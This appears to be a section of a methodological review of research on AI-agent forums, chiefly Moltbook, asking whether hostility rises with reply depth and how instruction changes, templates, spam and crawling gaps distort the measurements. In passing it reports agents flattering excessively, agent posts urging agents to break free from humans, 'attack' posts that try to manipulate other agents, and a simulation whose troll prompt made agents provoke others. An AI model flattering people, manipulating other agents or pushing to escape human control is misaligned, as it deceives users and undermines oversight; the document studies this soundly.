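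### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Moltbook has changed its instruction files several times, which lets researchers study their effects. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived copies of the files, dating from January 30 to March 5, 2026. They found six changes and compared activity before and after each, usually over seven days on either side.

| Date | Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
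| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| February 5 | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds; share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
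| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| February 25 | A puzzle before new posts become visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About March 1 | New checklist for each visit | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

These are measurements of volume and participation, not hostility. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour immediately, while general advice has little effect until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist.

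The comparisons have no control group, and some of their periods overlap. For example, the week after the February 5 change includes the new limits of February 8. It also includes February 9, for which *MoltNet* counted 356,389 of the mbc-20 trading posts described earlier. Those posts may explain much of the fall in the share of posts with a comment.

The effect of the February 8 limits is also less clear than it seems. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the limit of three, so the limit apparently didn't hold for all of them. If actions are posts plus comments, the average number of comments fell from about 29 to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments could cause a drop that large only if a few agents had written nearly all the comments. Alternatively, many newcomers after February 8 may have been accounts that only posted token commands.

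### The March redesign

The March redesign could matter most for reply depth. The old checklist had eight steps, none of which was to check for replies to the agent's own posts. The new one has four, and its first priority is responding to activity on those posts. It also discourages posting just because time has passed and encourages agents to upvote everything they enjoy.

An agent that answers a post from the feed writes a comment at depth 1. When an agent answers a comment on its own post, its reply is at depth 2 or deeper. If agents follow the new priority, post authors will write a larger share of the deep comments. Their tone may differ from that of other agents, since they may thank commenters or defend themselves.

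Suppose authors' replies are hostile 8% of the time and other agents' comments 4% of the time, at every depth. Authors write 10% of the comments at depth 2 before the redesign and 60% afterwards. The hostile share at depth 2 then rises from 4.4% to 6.4%, while at depth 1 it stays at 4%. The increase from depth 1 to depth 2 grows from 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, although no agent has become more hostile. If authors were friendlier than other agents, the redesign would instead make hostility appear to fall with depth.

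The same agent may be defensive under its own posts and friendly elsewhere, so a baseline for each agent wouldn't fully correct for this difference. The regression should also include whether the author of a reply wrote the original post.

It is unclear whether the redesign brought authors back to their threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that authors took part in 13.1% of threads before it and 12.7% after it, but the later period covers only four days. They date the redesign to about March 1 but split the data at March 5, when the archive first captured the new checklist, so the earlier period may include several days under the new instructions. Those who wrote the newest posts also had less time to return. A much better test would be to track the weekly share of depth-2 comments that come from the post's author, using the data that De Marzo and colleagues collected until October 2026.

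There is also little evidence that agents reliably follow explicit steps. The redesign's new instruction covered both comments and posts. Afterward, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

### Where the agreeable tone comes from

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a sycophantic tone, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, persisted through all six changes. They conclude that it comes from the language models, not the instructions. But they don't report measuring tone before and after each change, so they could have missed a modest shift.

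A tone that persists through six changes could also come from instructions that none of the changes removed. The checklist encouraged agents to "be the friend who shows up", and Dube and colleagues found similar lines, such as "Welcome them warmly" and "Respond politely with your perspective". To tell whether the tone comes from the model or from these instructions, researchers would have to run the same model without the instructions.

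Dube and colleagues trace much of what agents write to the contents of the context window. In their account, the files about an agent's identity and work supply many of its topics. Agents have no lasting memory of the feed, which encourages short, generic replies. The identity file describes the agent as waking up "fresh" each session, which prompts anxious reflections on memory and existence. The model also adds ideas from its training that appear nowhere in the files, such as comparisons with Stoic philosophy.

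The inspected agent's identity file encourages it to push back, while Moltbook's instructions encourage politeness. Politeness seems to prevail most of the time. Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of comments as pleasantries, promotion or stock responses, and found no identifiable topic in another 14.4%. These low-content categories make up 62.3% of comments but only 4.7% of posts. An agent that is instructed to comment but has nothing to add may well write a compliment.

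This could affect the depth curve too. If agents mostly leave compliments directly beneath posts, the compliments lower the hostile share at depth 1. Deeper comments will then seem more hostile because fewer of them are compliments. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that later replies were less often positive but hardly more often negative, which fits this explanation.

Dube and colleagues argue that the identity files have a strong influence because they come early in the context window, and models give more weight to text at the beginning than to text in the middle. But the post an agent is answering comes near the end, so this comparison doesn't show that the post has less influence than the files.

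The researchers did not test their explanation by changing the inspected agent's files. They expect, for example, that relaxing the instructions to be positive would lead to more fearful replies to fearful posts. A similar test for hostility would be to remove "Push back when it matters" from an identity file and measure whether hostile replies become rarer at each depth.

### Simulations that change the prompt

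Two sets of simulations changed the prompt directly. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues built agents modelled on 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. They used six language models: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, and one small and one large model from each of Mistral and DeepSeek. Each agent replied to the same tweets as the person it imitated. One version of the prompt gave only the person's political leaning, while the other gave their usernames, bio and 30 past tweets.

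About 5% of the people's own replies were toxic, meaning they scored above 0.6 on Perspective. All six models produced few toxic replies when the prompt gave only a political leaning. Toxic replies became more common when the prompt included past tweets, and the Google models produced them more often than the people did. The models answered the same tweets under both prompts, so the difference came from the prompt.

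For most models, more than half of the agents' replies were more toxic than the typical example tweet in their prompts. The toxicity of the smaller Google model's replies clustered near or above that of the most toxic example.

Hostility might therefore also grow from an agent's own posts. Chirper.ai's agents remember their earlier posts, which may work like the 30 past tweets. An agent that happens to write a few toxic posts would then have them in its prompt as examples, and could become more toxic without provocation. The same could happen within one thread if the agent can see its earlier comments when it writes its next reply. Nudo and colleagues tested only single replies, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

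Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, simulated whole discussions using a small and a large model from each of three open families, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all older than today's leading models. The main experiment had 720 discussions with 18,900 comments, and another 1,080 discussions with 32,400 comments tested separate parts of the design. The agents could see the last three comments. Each participant had a 30% chance of being a troll, with instructions to "annoy, frustrate, or provoke other users".

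This short instruction was enough to make agents toxic, although they refused requests for more specific toxic behaviour. In discussions moderated by an agent, Tsirmpas and colleagues compared the comments participants made after the moderator had responded to them. Trolls scored 0.150 higher than other participants on Perspective's toxicity scale from 0 to 1, after accounting for the toxicity of their own previous comments. For comparison, the average score in discussions without a moderator was 0.184.

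The other participants' behaviour is more relevant to escalation. With basic instructions, they ignored the trolls. When the prompt allowed them to express frustration and "react more strongly if you feel repeatedly provoked", they became more toxic as the number of trolls grew. So whether toxicity spread between agents depended on a few lines in the prompt.

The second prompt also raised toxicity when there were no trolls. Some of that rise may still have been a reaction to others, because discussions in the main design began with human comments from heated Reddit threads.

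Even in these provocative conditions, toxicity grew little during a discussion. Without a moderator, it rose by about 0.001 per turn on average, or roughly 0.015 over 15 turns. Only the small Llama model clearly escalated, so the choice of model mattered as well as the prompt. In the simulated Voat forum described earlier, the prompt also partly set the tone, since each persona included a level of toxicity.

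### Removing copies and grouping agents by template

On a live forum, researchers usually can't see agents' identity files, but they can look for repeated text. *MoltNet* counted a post title as a template if it appeared at least three times, and 30.4% of titles did. Comments have no titles, so researchers can compare their wording. One method lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each comment, then divides the number of sequences two comments share by the number of distinct sequences across the two. If the result is above, say, 0.8, the researcher treats the comments as near-duplicates and keeps only one. Very short comments need a separate rule, such as an exact match.

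Removing copies shows whether a result depends on repeated text, but it can also change what is being measured. Suppose 40 of 1,000 comments at depth 1 are hostile, and 500 of the others are copies of a few stock compliments. At depth 3, 8 of 100 comments are hostile and none is a copy. The hostile share rises from 4% to 8% with the copies included, but is about 8% at both depths without them. The first result describes what a reader of the forum sees, and the second describes the comments that agents wrote less mechanically. Researchers should report both, and should keep the copies in the record as possible parents because other agents may be reacting to them. For example, of 886 posts in which agents discussed the mbc-20 flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, *MoltNet* classed 305 as complaints.

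Removing near-duplicates won't catch templates that produce varied wording. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how similar each author's comments were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The account with the most Toxic, Manipulative or Malicious texts scored 0.934, so it mostly repeated itself. But five of the other accounts in the top ten scored only 0.50 to 0.53, and their profiles were strikingly alike:

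| Feature | Range across the five accounts |
|---|---|
| Toxic, Manipulative or Malicious texts | 13,304 to 16,390 |
| Share of their texts with one of these labels | 63.5% to 65.4% |
| Share of their texts labelled Edgy | 30.1% to 32.0% |
| Average similarity between their comments | 0.496 to 0.530 |

Such similar profiles suggest, but don't prove, that the five accounts share a template. Together they wrote 76,965 of these texts, or 11% of the total. Treating them as five independent agents would probably overstate the evidence.

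Researchers can group agents by their wording, posting times and profile descriptions. They should preferably use texts from threads outside the analysis, since otherwise the groups may reflect the hostility they want to explain. They can then give each group its own baseline and account for clustering by group when they calculate uncertainty.

If a rise in hostility disappears with these baselines, it probably occurred because different templates are common at different depths. A rise that remains may still come from instructions whose effect changes with depth, such as the instruction to criticise every text above. Grouping also can't isolate the effect of instructions that all agents share, because there is no group without them.

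### Comparing tone before and after an instruction change

Changes to a shared instruction file can help with that last problem. A researcher can collect threads that started and ended either before or after a change, follow them for equally long, and add a term to the regression recommended earlier:

C × (depth − 1 for a comment, 0 for a post) × (1 after the change, 0 before)

C is the difference between the depth slopes before and after the change. The regression should also allow the step from post to comment to differ between the two periods. If the slope is 0.2 percentage points per level before the change and 0.9 after, C is 0.7. If each slope has a margin of error of 0.5 and the two are independent, the margin for C is about 0.7, so this difference would be barely distinguishable from zero.

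The analysis should use agents that were active in both periods, because new agents may have a different tone. Researchers should also repeat the analysis for dates when the instructions did not change. If C is often just as large on those dates, the instruction change is probably not the cause.

This comparison can show that tone changed when the instructions did, but it can't identify which instruction was responsible if several changed together. The March redesign changed the priorities for replying, posting, upvoting and following at once. It also began about four days after the February 25 change, so a comparison of the surrounding weeks would mix the effects of both changes.

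### A randomised parent test

The most direct test of contagion is the parent swap proposed earlier, with the depth also held constant. It has five steps:

1. Choose real threads and a parent comment in each one.
2. Write two versions of that comment that make the same point at about the same length, one hostile and one neutral.
3. Give copies of the same agent the thread with a randomly chosen version. Keep the model, identity file, instructions, memory and all other comments the same.
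4. Generate many replies, and have human raters label them without seeing the parent.
5. Subtract the hostile share after neutral parents from the share after hostile parents.

The last step gives the effect of a hostile parent post. Researchers can repeat the test with different instructions to learn whether those also affect hostility. The percentages below are invented.

| Instructions | Neutral parent | Hostile parent | Effect of hostile parent |
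|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Ordinary, plus "challenge what you answer" | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| Ordinary, plus "you may react if provoked" | 4% | 14% | 10 points |

In this example, the instruction to challenge makes replies more hostile but doesn't make agents more sensitive to hostility. The permission to react makes them much more sensitive, roughly as it did in the troll simulations.

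If a hostile parent caused a difference as large as the one in *MoltNet*'s comparison of posts (3.6% against 13.7%), about 120 independent replies to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference between 2% and 3%, as in the first row of the table, would require about 3,800. The replies should come from many threads and agents, because 120 replies from one agent in one thread would reveal little about other agents or threads.

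Researchers should also record when an agent chooses not to reply. If agents tend to stay silent after hostile parent comments, the replies that remain are an unrepresentative sample. In simulations by Tsirmpas and colleagues, agents that could stay silent still replied 97.3% of the time. But those agents had only one discussion to join, whereas an agent on Moltbook can skip a hostile comment and answer something else.

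A randomised test shows how a particular agent responds when it has to answer a hostile parent post. It can't show how often agents on a live forum choose such posts, or how agents with unknown identity files would respond. It also measures only one step of a conversation. Repeating it at depths 1 and 3 would show whether agents respond more strongly deeper in a thread. To find out whether hostility keeps growing, researchers would need to let several agents continue the discussion after each version of the parent post and compare the share of hostile replies at every later depth.

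## Which threads grow deep, and who writes the deep replies

Agents on a live forum choose which comments to answer, and they leave most unanswered. The few deep replies may come from unusual threads or accounts, and a researcher's copy of the forum may be missing some of these replies. Each of these problems can make hostility appear to change with depth.

### How deep Moltbook threads go

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of commented threads never pass depth 1 and about 0.5% reach depth 3. Part of the apparent disagreement with other studies comes from how they number depth. Zhang and colleagues count direct comments as depth 0 and report a maximum depth of 4. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counts them as depth 1 and reports a maximum of 5, which is the same depth.

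Thread size also affects depth. A thread with a single comment can't pass depth 1, and the median commented thread has only two commenters. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with 25 to 99 comments were flat.

It is easier to compare the share of comments that answer another comment.

| Study | Comments collected | Share beyond depth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 115,031 | 7% |
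| Eziz | 223,317 | 13.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 345,580 | 11.2% |
| *The Moltbook Illusion* | 405,707 | 6.2% |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 11.25 million | 6.6% |

The table introduces two studies, Eziz's *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Zhang and colleagues and *The Moltbook Illusion* cover almost the same nine or ten days, yet one reports a share nearly twice the other's. Zhang and colleagues used the same public archive as Eziz, while *The Moltbook Illusion* used data taken directly from the site's interface. How researchers collect comments therefore probably matters as much as the dates.

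Maximum depth is even less reliable because it depends on a single thread and on how completely the crawler captured that thread. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a thread 47 levels deep, while the deepest chain in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, which uses a larger collection, has 7 levels.

De Marzo and colleagues report that the distribution of thread depth had one peak at launch and two over the full eight months, but they don't explain the change. Their main plot shows each discussion's depth divided by the square root of its number of comments. This ratio is 0.1 to 0.2 for a flat discussion of 25 to 99 comments and 0.3 to 0.6 for one of that size that reaches depth 3. Two peaks could therefore mean that discussions have separated into a flat kind and a nested kind. If different agents or subjects dominate each kind, a depth curve that pools all eight months will mostly compare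 one kind with the other.

### Replies that come at once or never

Eziz reports that in the first week, 9.4% of comments received a reply within five minutes and only 9.8% within an hour. Among comments that got a reply, the median wait was 4.55 seconds. So quarrels in which agents return to a thread over several hours to defend themselves must have been very rare.

Such quick replies may come from programs that watch for new comments, or from agents that write several comments in one visit. They may also reflect how briefly a post was visible. Agents added a post about every five seconds on average that week, so a page showing the newest 25 posts would have changed completely in about two minutes.

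Nearly all comments that received a reply were in "Social/Casual" communities, one of six groups into which Eziz sorted communities by name. In this group, which includes general chat, 10.95% of comments received a reply, compared with 1.8% in philosophy communities and 1.7% in technical ones. Combining these rates with each group's comment count shows that Social/Casual communities held 85% of all comments but 97% of those with a reply. A depth curve for that week would therefore describe almost only Social/Casual communities at depth 2, but a wider range of communities at depth 1.

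### A few accounts write much of the text

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the ten most active agents wrote 48% of all comments. Exact duplicates made up 51.2% of comments, and one text appeared 10,637 times.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar concentration within threads, where one agent other than the post's author often wrote most of the comments. They counted 58,747 cases in which such an agent wrote at least five comments in a thread, and 4,954 in which the post's author did.

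None of these studies reports who wrote the comments at each depth, but *The Moltbook Illusion* found strong promotional language in 27.8% of comments at depth 1, 7.2% at depth 2 and 4.3% at depth 3. This difference alone can make the hostile share of comments rise with depth. If promotional comments are never hostile and 5% of all other comments are hostile at every depth, the hostile share rises from 3.6% at depth 1 to 4.6% at depth 2 and 4.8% at depth 3.

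Some deep replies come from agents answering themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that 8.0% of replies were self-replies, but they don't give their depth. An agent's comment on its own post would be at depth 1, while a reply to its own comment would be deeper. Self-replies could make up at most about 70% of replies beyond depth 1, and only if none of them were at depth 1.

Self-replies can greatly inflate the reply risk ratio. Suppose 20% of replies to comments are self-replies that always have the same tone as their parent, and 10% of the other replies are hostile regardless of the parent's tone. Then 28% of replies to hostile parents are hostile, compared with 8% of replies to other parents. The ratio is 3.5, even though no agent has influenced another.

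### What ranking does to depth

A feed that sorts posts by votes or activity shows some posts to many more agents than others. De Marzo and colleagues say Moltbook's feed can rank posts by a vote-based score. Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl also recorded a separate "hot_score" for each post. Neither study gives the formula for hot_score, so it is unclear how much votes, comments and age count. It is also unknown which order most agents requested and which posts the site sent to each agent. Eziz names ranking and visibility as possible explanations for the shallow threads, but had no data to test them.

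*The Moltbook Illusion* found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents occurred on posts that had fewer than ten upvotes at the time. This is indirect evidence that new posts dominate the feed, but most posts never get ten upvotes, so agents that picked posts at random might produce a similar figure.

Hostile posts may well have received extra exposure. Zhang and colleagues used text patterns to identify "attack" posts, which include anti-human rhetoric and attempts to manipulate other agents. These posts had an average score of 309 and 8.0 comments, compared with 51 and 3.8 for other posts. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that negative posts averaged 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. Post length may explain part of both differences, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 84.8% of posts with at least 500 words received a comment, compared with 16.6% of posts with ten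 words or fewer.

Threads that start hostile don't necessarily supply most of the deep comments just because they get more comments overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hostile and average 3.6 comments each, while the others average one. In the hostile threads, 20% of comments at every depth are hostile, compared with 4% elsewhere. The table shows the results at two reply rates.

| Chance that a direct comment gets a reply | Hostile share, depth 1 | Hostile share, depth 2 |
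|---|---|---|
| 7% in all threads | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 7% in ordinary threads, 14% in hostile ones | 8.6% | 11.1% |

When every comment has the same chance of a reply, 29% of the comments at both depths come from hostile threads, so the curve is flat. It rises only if comments in hostile threads are also more likely to get replies. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of direct comments grows roughly in proportion to thread size, so busier threads don't seem to have a larger share of nested replies. This somewhat eases the concern about ranking, but it doesn't show whether hostile threads differ from other busy ones.

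Comparing whole threads is riskier, because a thread with more comments is more likely to have at least one that gets a reply. In this example, every comment has the same 7% chance of getting a reply, but hostile posts start 10% of all threads and about 27% of those that pass depth 1. Someone who compared deep threads with flat ones would find the deep threads more hostile, even though hostility did not change with depth in any thread.

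### Missing and repeated comments

Moltbook's interface returns at most 100 comments per request, down from 1,000 in the site's first days. De Marzo and colleagues combined several requests to rebuild larger threads, but could guarantee that a thread was complete only if it had fewer than 100 comments. They therefore excluded larger threads from their analysis of depth, which removed only 0.49% of posts but about 62% of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that they could not page through deep threads using the interface, so they crawled 7,243 busy posts again to retrieve the nested comments.

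An incomplete crawl can make the measured share of hostile replies too low or too high, depending on which threads are missing replies. Suppose half the comments at each depth come from quiet threads, where 4% are hostile, and half from busy threads, where 12% are. The true share is 8% at every depth. If a crawler misses three quarters of the nested replies in busy threads only, the measured share beyond depth 1 falls to 5.6%. If it misses three quarters of those in quiet threads only, the share rises to 10.4%.

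Repeated crawls also create duplicate records. Zerhoudi and colleagues removed 14,556 of them, only 0.2% of their comments. But duplicates can matter more at depths with few comments, so researchers should remove them by comment ID before computing anything.

Eziz found that the public archive has no comments for 41.7 hours, from the morning of January 31 to early February 2, although it has 38,166 posts from that period. The reply rate did not change when comments written shortly before the gap were excluded. The gap could have a larger effect on measured hostility, because it includes the hour in which Jiang and colleagues found most of their toxic posts, and any quarrels beneath those posts are missing from the archive.

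Spam can have a much larger effect. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all comments, almost all of them on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator ran all four.

Suppose all these comments were direct replies to posts, and 5% of all other comments were hostile at every depth. If none of the flood comments were hostile, the hostile share at depth 1 would drop to 3.3%, and hostility would seem to rise after depth 1. If all of them were hostile, the share at depth 1 would be 38%, and hostility would seem to fall sharply after that. The second case is hard to rule out without reading the comments, because three of the four accounts also wrote some of the site's highest-scoring posts, which urged agents to seek autonomy or break free from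 humans.

Hidden posts mainly affect the comparison between posts and comments. In the week after Moltbook introduced its puzzle for new posts on February 25, 66.8% of posts were pending and not yet visible, up from 28.7% the week before. Other agents can rarely reply to a post they can't see, so pending posts add many texts at depth 0 and almost none at deeper levels. If 6% of that week's visible posts and none of its pending posts were hostile, counting both would lower the hostile share at depth 0 to 2% and make comments seem more hostile by comparison. Spam filters raise a similar problem, since Moltbook flagged 10.0% of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data as spam but only 1.1% of the comments. Deleted texts need the same two calculations as removed comments in the human baseline.

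### Can posting times reveal a human?

A hostile post may come from a person who told an agent what to write. If people write the posts and agents write the replies, a change in hostility after depth 0 may only reflect the change of author. *The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate the two by timing. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

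coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts / mean interval

An agent with a value below 0.5 counts as autonomous, and one with a value above 1 counts as human-influenced. Only 7,807 of the 22,020 agents had the three posts needed to calculate this value. Of these, 26.5% fell in the autonomous range, 36.8% in the human-influenced range and the rest in between.

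The study then looked for the first agent to write about each of six subjects that had attracted public attention. Three of the six agents were in the human-influenced range, two had too few posts to classify, and none was in the autonomous range. The remaining agent, the first to post anti-human content, had a value of 0.881, which counts as "mixed". The study concludes that people were behind the viral anti-human manifestos, but its timing evidence on them is inconclusive. The search terms included "humans are" and "obsolete", so the first match may not have been a manifesto.

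Timing is a doubtful sign of human involvement anyway. The four schedules below are invented, and all are fully automatic.

| Schedule | Coefficient of variation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every 4 hours | 0 | autonomous |
| Checks the site every 4 hours and posts on a random quarter of visits | 0.87 | mixed |
| Posts every 4 hours, with one 44-hour interruption among 11 intervals | 1.5 | human-influenced |
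| Sends ten posts one second apart, then waits 4 hours | 3.0 | human-influenced |

An agent that decides on most visits that it has nothing to post would therefore look much like the first anti-human author. Small samples make the classification even less reliable. Three posts give only two intervals, and an agent that posts at completely random times has a 35% to 50% chance of being classified as autonomous, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation.

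Bursts like those in the last row are common on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their dataset and classed 99 as irregular. About 26% of the intervals between these agents' actions were shorter than a second, and the busiest agent had a median interval of 0.012 seconds. No person prompts an agent that fast, so the irregularity must come largely from scripts. These intervals include comments, while *The Moltbook Illusion* uses only posts, so the same agent could look irregular in one study and regular in the other.

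But *The Moltbook Illusion* has an example among posts too. It classed a group of 118 identical posts with the slogan "No more humans" as very irregular and therefore human-influenced. They closely match the slogans that Hackerclaw posted in rapid succession. A person presumably chose the slogan, but a script almost certainly sent the posts. High irregularity can therefore mean a person typing prompts, a script working in bursts, or a computer that its owner switches off at night.

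*The Moltbook Illusion* offers three further arguments for its method:

- Irregular agents more often belonged to X accounts with no followers (28.5% of the most irregular, 18.3% of the most regular), and their posts were more promotional. This is real evidence that timing is related to something, but spam scripts would produce the same pattern.
- After a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But any agent that posted both before and after the outage has a very long interval in its record, which raises its coefficient, as in the table. The description of the method mentions no correction for this.
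- Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.14% afterwards, which the study attributes to people having to reconnect their agents. The launch craze was also fading, however, and the mix of subjects changed at the same time.

The study also reports that 96.6% of anti-human content was at depth 0, and cites this as evidence that people broadcast it. This is striking if depth 0 contains only posts, which make up 18% of the texts. But the formula for comment depth doesn't make clear whether direct comments also count as depth 0. If they do, about 95% of all texts are at depth 0, so anti-human content is distributed much like everything else.

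Finally, the study estimates that human influence halves every 0.65 levels of depth. That estimate comes from features such as text length, which drops from 108 words in posts to 19 at depth 2 in threads started by human-influenced agents, and from 113 to 22 in threads started by autonomous agents. Since the decline is nearly the same in both, it mostly shows that replies are shorter than posts, and it is not evidence that the effect of a hostile human prompt fades after two replies.

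A better test would use agents whose operators agree to record every prompt. Researchers could then check whether they can tell human prompting from scripts using posting intervals, bursts or anything else in the public data. Until then, they can report results separately for agents that post in rapid bursts, without claiming to know whether a human or a script prompted them.

### Correcting for selection

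Several corrections can reduce these problems, though each leaves something out.

Comparing comments within threads, using the thread baselines recommended earlier, also removes differences in overall exposure between posts. It doesn't correct for nested replies that the crawler missed.

Each account should have its own baseline, which Ben chaabane and colleagues also recommend for future work on sentiment. Accounts that apparently share an operator should count as one cluster, like agents that share a template. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical texts, for 13.7% of agents. An account baseline can't correct for a person who takes over an agent only during quarrels, because the account's behaviour then changes within the thread.

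Self-replies should not count as replies when calculating the depth slope or the reply risk ratio, but, like near-duplicates, they should stay in the data as possible parents. Replies between accounts with a shared operator are also worth excluding, because they are self-replies from a second account.

To correct for unequal exposure, researchers can save the feed every few minutes, in each available order, and count how often each post appears near the top. They can then weight each comment by 1 divided by its post's count. Suppose one group of posts appeared 12 times each and has 120 comments, 20% of them hostile, while another appeared 3 times each and has 30 comments, 4% of them hostile. The unweighted hostile share is 16.8%. With weights of 1/12 and 1/3, both groups count equally and the share is 12%. The weighted share estimates how hostile the comments would be if all posts had equal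 exposure, while the unweighted share describes the comments agents wrote.

The count should include only appearances before the comment in question, because a quarrel can push a post up the feed as well as lengthen the thread. Posts that never appeared in a saved feed have no usable weight, so researchers should report the number of such posts.

**Sampling by time is better than sampling by rank.** A list of top posts contains threads that have already attracted attention, perhaps because of a quarrel. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing posts at random from a chronological list and following each for the same length of time. To analyze how long posts stay active, De Marzo and colleagues similarly took posts from the 15th of each month from February to August and followed them for 30 days. Most posts went quiet within hours, so a follow-up of a few days would capture most replies.

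Random sampling finds few deep threads. Only about one in 560 posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data started a thread that reached depth 3, so finding 1,000 such threads would take about 560,000 randomly chosen posts. If a complete chronological list is available, it takes less work to label every thread that reaches depth 3 and a random 2% of the others. Giving each of those others a weight of 50 makes the sample represent the whole list, and the raters still spend most of their time on threads where hostility had a chance to grow.
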